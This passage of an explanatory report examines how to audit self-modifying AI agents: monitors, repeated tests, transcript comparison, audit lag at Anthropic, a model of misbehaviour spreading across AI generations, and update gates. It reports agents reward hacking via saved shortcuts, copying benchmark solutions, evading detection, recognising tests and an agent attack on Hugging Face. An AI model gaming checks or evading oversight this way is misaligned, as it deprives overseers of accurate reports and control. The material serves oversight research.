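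On the WebArena benchmark, an agent without memory solved 54.8% of tasks. Adding ReasoningBank, a memory system, raised this to 56.3%, an increase within chance variation. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank solved only 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another. The standard order starts with easier tasks, which may have helped the agent learn useful lessons early.

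Some tasks required the agent to find the distance between two places, but the map website didn't always load. The agent sometimes used the haversine formula instead, which gives the shortest distance over a globe and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The earlier the agent saved the formula, the more often it came up in later tasks. Ye and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, because the score rewarded a method that nobody had intended.

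The researchers could find this shortcut because the memories were ordinary text, but there were too many for them to read them all. An AI monitor could, though it would also need to know a lot about the agents' situation. For example, some memories contained advice to ask the user for confirmation. That is usually sensible, but these agents had no way to contact a user, so the advice could make them wait until they ran out of time.

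### Reviewing each change

A monitor could review every code edit and memory entry as the agent makes it. Shao and colleagues tested something similar by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects and asking agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the time. Telling it to assess each project's safety first raised the refusal rate to 69.0%, but it still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

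It's harder to tell a monitor to look for a problem nobody has thought of. In one programming benchmark, some agents found the official solutions in the project's history and copied them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". Claude recognised the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

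### Rerunning the same tests

A fixed set of behavioural tests measures what the agent does, whatever the reason. It would have caught the refusal problem in the three-answer workflow if it had included harmful requests.

Small changes are easy to miss if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of harmful requests, each update lowers this by half a point, and the developer accepts any drop of up to two points. Every update passes, yet after 40 updates the agent refuses only 75%. If the developer had compared each version with the original, the fifth update would have exceeded the limit.

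Real scores also vary by chance. With 200 test requests and a true refusal rate of 95%, the measured rate typically varies by about 1.5 points, three times the effect of one update. Memory adds to this variation because an early success or failure changes which lessons the agent saves. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with the memory system ReasoningBank.

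A developer needs to run a benchmark several times after each change, and to apply a statistical test if they will use the scores to decide whether to accept the change. One run through WebArena's 812 tasks cost about $25, so three runs after each of 80 changes would cost about $6,000.

### Comparing transcripts without a list of problems

Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, is meant for behaviour that nobody thought to test. It starts with transcripts from at least two groups, such as two models attempting the same tasks. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, leaving out details such as file names. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions are close together. For each point p on the map, it calculates:

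Δ(p) = density of this group's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

A high value means that one group does something much more often than the others. Hodoscope selects examples from the distinctive areas for a person to read. It doesn't determine whether the behaviour is bad.

On the Commit0 benchmark, this revealed a loophole that the maintainers then fixed. Agents were supposed to rewrite missing code, but five models had been able to recover the original from the project's history. After the fix, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

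Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. In three tests, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 with Hodoscope and 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Hodoscope worked about as well when older, weaker models wrote and sorted the summaries, which is encouraging for cases where the monitor is less capable than the agent it watches.

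Before Hodoscope, a 2023 research agenda by Quintin Pope and colleagues, *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, proposed automated comparisons between models to detect behavioural drift when AI systems help to train other AI systems. Hodoscope makes this general kind of comparison practical, but its tests compared different models or different tasks, not successive versions of one agent.

With an archive like the DGM's, a developer could run an old version and a new one on the same tasks and compare the results. New tools would probably cause many harmless differences. A flaw that both versions shared would barely stand out, and a rare flaw might not produce a visible cluster of differences. As with fixed tests, a developer who compared only neighbouring versions could miss a slow drift.

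Nobody has tested all three methods on the same self-modifying agent. Judging by the evidence for each, they would probably catch different things:

| Change | Reviewing the change | Fixed tests | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance shortcut saved to memory | Likely, if the reviewer knows the task requires a real route | Only if a test includes a map that fails to load | Likely, if the old version rarely did it |
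| Three answers, with the most detailed one chosen | Unlikely | Likely, if the tests include harmful requests | Shows extra attempts, which look harmless |
| Lesson that refunds earn high ratings | Likely | Likely, if the tests include unreasonable requests | Likely, once refunds become common |

A developer could use transcript comparison to find new problems, then add them to the fixed tests and the reviewer's instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried the last step by giving AI judges six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had found. The AUROC of the weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 61.9% to 68.4%. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught only 58.0% of cheating with the examples, down from 86.0% without them. The researchers suspect the examples made it focus too narrowly on those particular tricks.

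## What happens when a system changes faster than it can be audited?

Reading an agent's edits, rerunning tests and comparing transcripts all take time, and a system that modifies itself may have changed again before the results are ready. *Audit lag* is the time between a change in a system and the end of an audit that covers it. The best evidence about audit lag comes from an outside assessment of Anthropic, where people still direct the changes. For systems with more control over their own development, there is little evidence beyond a mathematical model.

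### A weekly version and an eleven-week audit

Suppose a system produces a new version every week, and one team needs 11 weeks to audit a version. The team starts on version 0 in week 0. When it reports in week 11, version 11 is already running, so the report is 11 versions out of date. The team then starts on version 11 and reports in week 22, so it audits only one version in every 11.

Most changes take longer than 11 weeks to be audited. A change that first appears in version 1 takes 21 weeks, because the next audit starts ten weeks later and lasts 11 weeks. The average for versions 1 to 11 is 16 weeks. If the system makes a change in version 3 and reverses it in version 7, no audit covers it, although versions 3 to 6 may have produced code or training data that is still in use.

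If an audit takes T weeks, a new version appears every τ weeks and k teams work in parallel, the share of versions they can audit is:

coverage = kτ/T, up to a maximum of 1

Eleven teams that start a week apart can therefore audit every version. This cuts the average lag from 16 weeks to 11, but adding more teams can't cut it further. Each report still describes a system eleven versions old unless the audits get shorter or the system changes less often.

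Assessments of the whole field have the same problem. The first International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say they published an interim update because one report a year could not keep up. Even a developer can be days behind its own system. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

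### When an old audit still applies

An old audit is still informative if repeating it on the current version would lead to the same conclusion. This is certain only when the weights, scaffold and memory are identical to the audited ones, for example after the developer reverses a bad update. Any other version requires a rule for deciding whether the old audit still applies.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. Fixing the scope in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide after an update that the old audit covers the new version.

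The size of a change is a poor basis for such a scope. In the workflow example from the study of misevolution, changing one number would have removed most of an agent's refusals, while Tsatsos's probes still ranked requests well after a model had trained on 800,000 new examples. It may be better to use the margin by which a system passed:

updates covered = (limit − measured value) / largest likely increase per update

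Suppose an auditor finds that a system can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the audit's conclusion holds as long as that figure is no higher than 50%. If no update is likely to add more than 3 percentage points, the conclusion should hold through ten updates. If the system is updated weekly and the audit takes 11 weeks, the eleventh update could invalidate the conclusion before the auditor publishes it.

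The calculation also assumes that future updates will resemble past ones. The customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds behaved stably for 50 rounds, so a margin based on those rounds would have been far too generous.

An evaluator could also assess the developer instead of a particular version. METR (2025) announced plans for periodic assessments of each company as a whole. Findings about how a company trains and monitors its models may stay true through many versions, but they can't show whether the latest version has a backdoor.

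### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews.

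METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Progress was measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made as much measured progress during METR's 11-week assessment as it used to make in 21 weeks.

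METR was more cautious overall. It estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the benchmark data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

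METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, although it considered that number very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarising METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

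Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic also declined a small number of METR's requests for data. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

The redactions also make the assessment go out of date sooner. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times. If Anthropic runs short of suitable training data next spring, outsiders would need a new assessment to find out whether METR had considered that possibility.

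### New models during the assessment

Anthropic kept training models while METR worked on its assessment. The assessment refers to three unreleased ones as Models 2, 3 and 4. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports when each finished training. The table adds releases listed in *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
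| July | Model 2 finishes training |
| 12 August | METR begins its assessment |
| August–September | Model 3 finishes training |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September–October | Model 4 finishes training |
| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

If METR had spent the 11 weeks auditing Model 2, two successors would have finished training before METR published. METR was instead measuring a trend, so it could add each new model's scores as they became available. Anthropic's technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7, and scores from newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

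Outsiders who followed only the released models could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public data also fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Only data from the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

But a benchmark trend is weak evidence about safety. Models 3 and 4 could continue the same curve whether or not they were more likely than Model 2 to deceive their users. Finding out would have required auditing each of them.

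### An early warning that came late

On the same day, METR published a second review, which shows how long a particular finding can take. Anthropic had released a Risk Report in August. Its main claim about research speed was that AI had made Anthropic's internal research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further gains.

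Doubling in speed is an important threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, Anthropic had trained at least two more models.

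METR had also read a private version of the Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. More frequent audits would not have fixed this part of the problem, since Anthropic already had the information in August.

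A threshold defined as a rate is also slow to confirm. The threshold of 2 falls well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and narrowing the interval requires scores from more models. The system changes further while an evaluator waits for a precise answer, but an evaluator who reports early may have little evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were not detailed enough.

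### Replies and criticism

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, partly because the information was commercially sensitive. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including the company's position under its safety policy.

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold in its policy. Anthropic meets that threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

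On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all leading labs. METR's assessment took 78 days, far longer than the 14-day wait would have allowed. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

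### How much there is to audit

Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from the computing power they have for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

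algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff gave METR a similar figure, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those informal polls very weak evidence.

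If Cotra is roughly right, benchmark scores understate how much harder auditing becomes, because capabilities may improve twice as fast while the amount of code and the number of experiments grow several times faster. Auditors can also use AI, as METR did to analyse data, but interviews with Anthropic's staff still happened at human speed.

### A model of misbehaviour and its detection

Audit lag matters more if an undetected problem can spread to later versions. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this process in 2026. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative labour, which tends to produce successors that are easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to do the opposite. EleutherAI counts labour by the task, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes both kinds.

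The main variables are:

- q_u, the uncooperative share of AI labour
- q_h, human labour relative to AI labour, which halves whenever AI labour doubles
- b, the stock of known misbehaviour that nobody has fixed
- s, the stock of known misbehaviour that developers have fixed
- e, the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape detection

The observed and fixed shares of misbehaviour are:

O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

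O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

If b is 22, s is 28 and e is 50, developers observe 50% of misbehaviour but have fixed only 28%. The share they have fixed determines how much they can suppress.

New uncooperative labour comes partly from existing uncooperative labour, which reproduces itself. The rest is *leakage*, which cooperative AI and people produce by accident, for example by overlooking a flaw in a training method. Fixes intercept the same share of both:

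F_u = (1 − O_fix)(leakage + k·q_u)

Here k measures how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour. Its central value is 1, which gives neither an advantage apart from leakage. If F is all new production, the uncooperative share changes as follows:

q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

The share moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new production at a speed set by γ. The prime means the rate of change per unit of time, where one unit is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

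The three stocks change too:

b′ = F_m/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = F_e/F − e

F_m is new detection work by people and cooperative AI. F_e includes deliberate evasion and blind spots that appear because there is more automation to watch. Developers fix known problems at rate ρ. Each equation ends by subtracting the stock itself because the model measures stocks relative to a growing amount of AI labour.

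EleutherAI's central value for ρ is 1.27. Combined with its assumption that AI labour doubles 2.4 times a year, this means a known problem takes 5.7 months to fix on average. Once the fixed stock is stable, s is 1.27 times b, as in the example with 28 and 22.

### What happens if fixes take just as long

The model keeps ρ constant however fast AI labour grows, which assumes that fixing speeds up to match. If AI labour instead started doubling twice as often but fixes still took 5.7 months, ρ would fall to 0.635. If developers still observed half of all misbehaviour, the share that gets fixed would drop from 28% to 19%.

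The table shows the effect in a simplified version of the model that leaves out human labour, holds the fixed share constant and sets k to 1. It also uses EleutherAI's assumption that when fixes intercept uncooperative labour, 70% of that labour is lost and the rest becomes cooperative. The leakage rates are only examples.

| Leakage from cooperative labour | Long-run uncooperative share, 28% fixed | Long-run uncooperative share, 19% fixed |
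|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 4% | 10% | 16% |

In both rows, slower fixing raises the uncooperative share by about 60%, even though developers detect as much as before. Finding a problem quickly is of limited use if several new versions inherit it before anyone fixes it.

### From 5% to 25%

In EleutherAI's central run of the full model, the uncooperative share starts at 5%. AI labour equals human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years after that, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the boundary of high risk. The share passes 20% more than five years after AI labour equals human labour, and eventually settles at about 25%.

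Other plausible settings fail faster. EleutherAI did many runs, drawing the uncertain values at random each time. Among the runs that ended above 20%, half had passed 20% by the time AI labour was about ten times human labour, about 1.4 years after the two were equal. The fastest quarter passed it within about five months. None of these runs has a particular moment when people hand over control, and nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour.

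According to EleutherAI, any one of these changes could bring the long-run share just under 10%:

- leakage is half the central estimate
- uncooperative systems reproduce about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones
- detection and repair are three to six times as effective

Developers have the most control over the last of these, and EleutherAI concludes that they currently invest too little in safety. Small changes in the other direction can cause the uncooperative pool to take over completely.

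Observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, so a developer would often get some warning. But if the developer observes only half of all misbehaviour, a true share of 25% looks like 12.5%. An observed share of 5% could mean a true share of 10% if the developer observes half of the misbehaviour, or 20% if it observes a quarter. EleutherAI found that every run with a good outcome has a bad counterpart that looks almost the same to the developer.

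EleutherAI warns that several important values in the model rest on "weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments", and that better evidence could easily overturn them. These values include the share of misbehaviour that developers observe today, the rate of leakage, how well uncooperative systems reproduce, and whether evasion is easier than detection. The model also assumes that all current misbehaviour is self-propagating, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a small part of it ever becomes self-propagating, the uncooperative pool stays small.

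Some of the model's simplifications make its outlook too optimistic. It assumes that developers never suppress cooperative work by mistake, but when harmful updates are rare, most of a detector's alarms may be false. It also assumes that all uncooperative systems are equally able to reproduce, but a few unusually effective ones could come to dominate. The 25% figure is therefore better read as the result of one set of guesses than as a forecast.

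### Auditing old versions with new methods

Developers can measure one of the uncertain values, but only after a delay. They can keep an old checkpoint and audit it again with a newer method, and the difference between the two results shows how much the first audit missed. Suppose an audit in March flags 5% of a model's tasks, and a better method flags 8% of the same tasks a year later. If the new flags are correct, the first audit caught at most 63% of the misbehaviour, since the new method probably misses some as well.

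EleutherAI calls these *retrospective audits* and defines a behaviour as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature audit of the same model, scaffold and development context would eventually flag it. The group predicted that newer methods would find more misbehaviour in the same model and reports some support for this in the documentation Anthropic publishes with its models.

Old audits are also worth repeating on new models. Suppose the same developer applies both methods to both versions:

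| Method | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | 4% |
| New | 8% | 9% |

Judged by the old method alone, the update appears to have made the system slightly safer. The new method shows the opposite, perhaps because the system now misbehaves in ways the old method can't detect. A developer who compared the original 5% with the latest 9% couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the better method and how much from the update.

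If new methods keep finding problems in recent models but almost no more in old ones, auditors may have found most of the old models' problems. EleutherAI notes that this pattern has not yet appeared. Even if it did, it would not be proof, because progress in auditing might have stalled, or a capable system might be controlling which misbehaviour auditors discover. The results could also arrive too late to influence decisions about the systems then in use.

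The developer of a self-modifying agent would have to save its memory and tools along with each version's weights. Even with an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, an auditor can rerun an old agent only if the model behind it is still available.

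## Can a change be checked before it takes effect?

A developer can avoid audit lag by checking each change before it takes effect. The system proposes an update, but the current version keeps running unless the update passes a check, called a *gate*. The gate could require a mathematical proof or good enough test results. Most of the evidence on gates is mathematical, with some experiments on small models and on agents that edit their own scaffolds.

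### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an especially strict check that a change must pass before it takes effect. One part of a Gödel machine's program solves problems, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

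The machine tries rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program alone. It then makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone would mean continuing to search, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting to find a better one. The machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is useful according to the current one.

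Such a proof is only as good as its axioms. If the utility function rewards the wrong thing, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is "beneficial". *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and proof needed for changes to complex learning systems.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

According to Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this to automatic gates, which accept or reject updates. Ideally, a gate would always reach a decision, never accept an update that isn't an improvement, and never reject one that is.

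Suppose such a gate exists, the correct output is 1, and the current program outputs 0. Someone writes a new program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects a program that is better, so no gate can meet all three requirements.

Moser and colleagues show that adding randomness doesn't help if the gate's error rate must be at most one third. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the system may still learn to predict the gate from its decisions. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person. It also describes the worst case, so a gate could still judge most real updates correctly.

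One option is to accept that the gate will miss some improvements. A gate that requires a valid proof won't accept a bad update if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many good ones. Schmidhuber accepts this limitation. His machine ignores any change it can't prove is an improvement, and he argues that people face the same limits.

Another way is to consider a finite number of candidate programs and judge them only by what they do within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The troublesome program is no longer a problem because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit.

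However, this gate can be wrong about anything that happens after the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe how this can let a program get worse without any intent to cheat. In their example, a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly, so its measured score is 0. The first update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another, while the other eight stay slow. The measured score rises to 1, but the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, all accepted by the gate, the measured score is 5 and the program solves only five tasks. They recommend retesting occasionally with a longer time limit.

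### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used *tiling agents* to study a further problem faced by a system that approves its own successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, explains that these agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which creates a repeating pattern.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it looks for a general guarantee that covers any action b:

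if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

By Löb's theorem, the agent's proof system, T, can prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if T can also prove that the action is safe. If T proved this guarantee for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. A trustworthy T can't do that, so the agent can't approve a successor that also uses T. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent could trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less.

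*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes simple agents of this kind that can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports a possible solution. Stuart Armstrong had noted that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents would keep their properties over time. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

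A developer can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the gate outside the system. The gate then doesn't need a general proof that the successor reasons well, because it will check each later update separately. The drawback is that the system can't improve the gate.

### Proving that a small change is safe

Proof is more practical if the gate considers only small changes to the weights. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, uses this rule:

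r = m / L

Here m is the system's current safety margin, L is the most its behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights, and r is the largest change the gate accepts. Suppose a robot arm always stays at least 6 cm from an obstacle, and a weight change of length 1 could move its path by at most 200 cm. Any change shorter than 0.03 is then safe, whatever its direction. Many larger changes may be safe too, but the gate rejects them.

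Scrivens compares this with a classifier that estimates from a few features whether a change is safe. If the classifier may let through only one in a million unsafe changes, it accepts at most about 87 in a million safe ones. A proof-based gate might accept 500,000. But the figure of 87 is for a weak classifier, whose average scores for safe and unsafe changes are only one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, the same formula gives a limit of about 40,000.

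In a test on the small language model GPT-2, the proof-based gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. The updates had 147,456 adjustable numbers, and the guarantee relied on an estimate of L. Scrivens obtained guarantees without estimating L only for updates with up to 17,408 numbers.

The method also needs a safety property with a measurable margin. A robot's distance from an obstacle is measurable, but it's hard to measure how close a chatbot is to deceiving its user. After each accepted change, the gate has to recalculate the margin, or the total change has to stay within the original limit.

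### How many clean tests are enough?

Most gates have to rely on tests. The simplest gate accepts any update that scores higher than the current version, but some updates score higher by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tried a gate like this on question-answering and programming agents. On average, 45.59% of the updates the gate accepted were not real improvements.

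Suppose the gate instead runs n trials and accepts an update only if none fail. An update with a true failure rate of 1% passes with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% at 299 trials, so 299 clean trials support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

That covers one update. If 100 updates in a row each had a failure rate of 1%, the gate would almost certainly accept at least one of them. To keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance at or below 5%, the developer can allow each update an equal share, 0.05/100, or 0.0005:

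n ≥ ln(0.0005) / ln(0.99)

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 757.

| Number of updates | Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for each update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 1% | 757 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 986 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 7,598 |

Covering more updates takes relatively few extra trials, but ruling out a rarer failure takes far more. Money may not be the main obstacle, since 757 trials would cost about $23 at the price of the WebArena website tasks, about 3 cents each. But even if the developer runs all the trials at once, the check takes at least as long as the longest trial.

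This gate also rejects many good updates. An update with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail at least one of 757 trials 53% of the time. The gate could allow a few failures, but it would then need more trials for the same confidence.

The calculation makes three assumptions:

- *The test cases resemble real use.* If an agent starts taking on legal work, 757 clean trials on programming tasks are little evidence about how it will behave.
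- *The trials are independent.* If the 757 trials are minor variations on 50 situations, they may be worth little more than 50 trials, which would support only a failure rate below about 14%.
- *The system behaves the same way in tests and in use.* If it can recognise a test, extra trials of the same kind don't help.

The system also mustn't tailor its proposals to the test cases. The developer can draw new test cases after the system has committed to an update, but a system that makes hundreds of proposals could quickly use up a carefully made collection.

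### Spending an error budget

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test of this kind. Before each test, the developer freezes both versions and the scoring rule, and reserves part of a total error budget. SGM then runs both versions on the same cases and accepts the new one only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. The reserved part of the budget is used up even if the new version is rejected.

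An equal split requires knowing the number of updates in advance. If it is unknown, the developer can give update number k this share of a total budget δ:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The shares add up to at most δ, however many updates there are. If δ is 5% and the failure rate may be at most 1%, the first update needs 368 trials without a failure and the hundredth needs 1,216.

In one experiment, SGM accepted an update to an image classifier that improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It rejected the next one, which had scored 0.4 points higher in earlier tests but showed no gain on 25,000 newly drawn cases.

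In a simulation of a small numerical task, a gate that used only eight quick comparisons accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs. SGM made no such mistakes in 2,000 runs, but needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5% error for each update with no overall budget, also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than SGM. In other simulations, SGM made fewer mistakes than the simpler gate but ended with lower performance because it rejected more real improvements. Nearly all the mistakes SGM avoided involved updates that had no effect rather than harmful ones.

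*PACE* (2026) controls the error for each update separately. With a 5% limit, it could accept five of 100 useless updates on average.

Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, controls the expected share of accepted updates that are worse by some set amount, so it is less strict than SGM, which is meant to avoid even one mistake. In their experiments, TRUST reduced the share of accepted updates that weren't improvements from 45.59% to 2.78%, and it achieved the highest average final gain. But small tolerated losses can add up over many updates, as they do when a developer compares each version only with the previous one. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software that examined this problem under the name *bio-creep*.

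These methods certify an average score, so an update could pass by doing better on thousands of ordinary tasks even if it did something disastrous once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

### When a better score stops being evidence

A system can also change in ways that make its test scores less informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a system that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two groups. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, even a random one. If the system keeps raising the degree to improve its score, it will eventually fit all its data perfectly without learning anything that applies to new data.

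Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a family of models by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. They prove that standard learning guarantees still hold under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the versions the system could turn into, taken together. A limit on each version separately isn't enough, because the system chooses among all of them.

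One proposed gate accepts a new version of the system only if it meets two conditions. The new version must come from a family with limited capacity, which the developer fixes in advance. Its error on separate data must also be at least 2ε + τ lower than the current version's, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.

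If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error has to fall by 5 points, and the true error then very probably falls by at least 1 point. This also limits how often the system can improve. If it starts with an error of 30% and the best permitted version has an error of 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 updates.

The proofs assume that the data keep coming from the same source, which may not be true for an agent that takes on new kinds of work. For a large neural network, standard capacity bounds are usually too loose to give a useful ε. The guarantee also fails if the system can weaken the gate, so Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget out of the system's reach.

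### Undoing changes and limiting them

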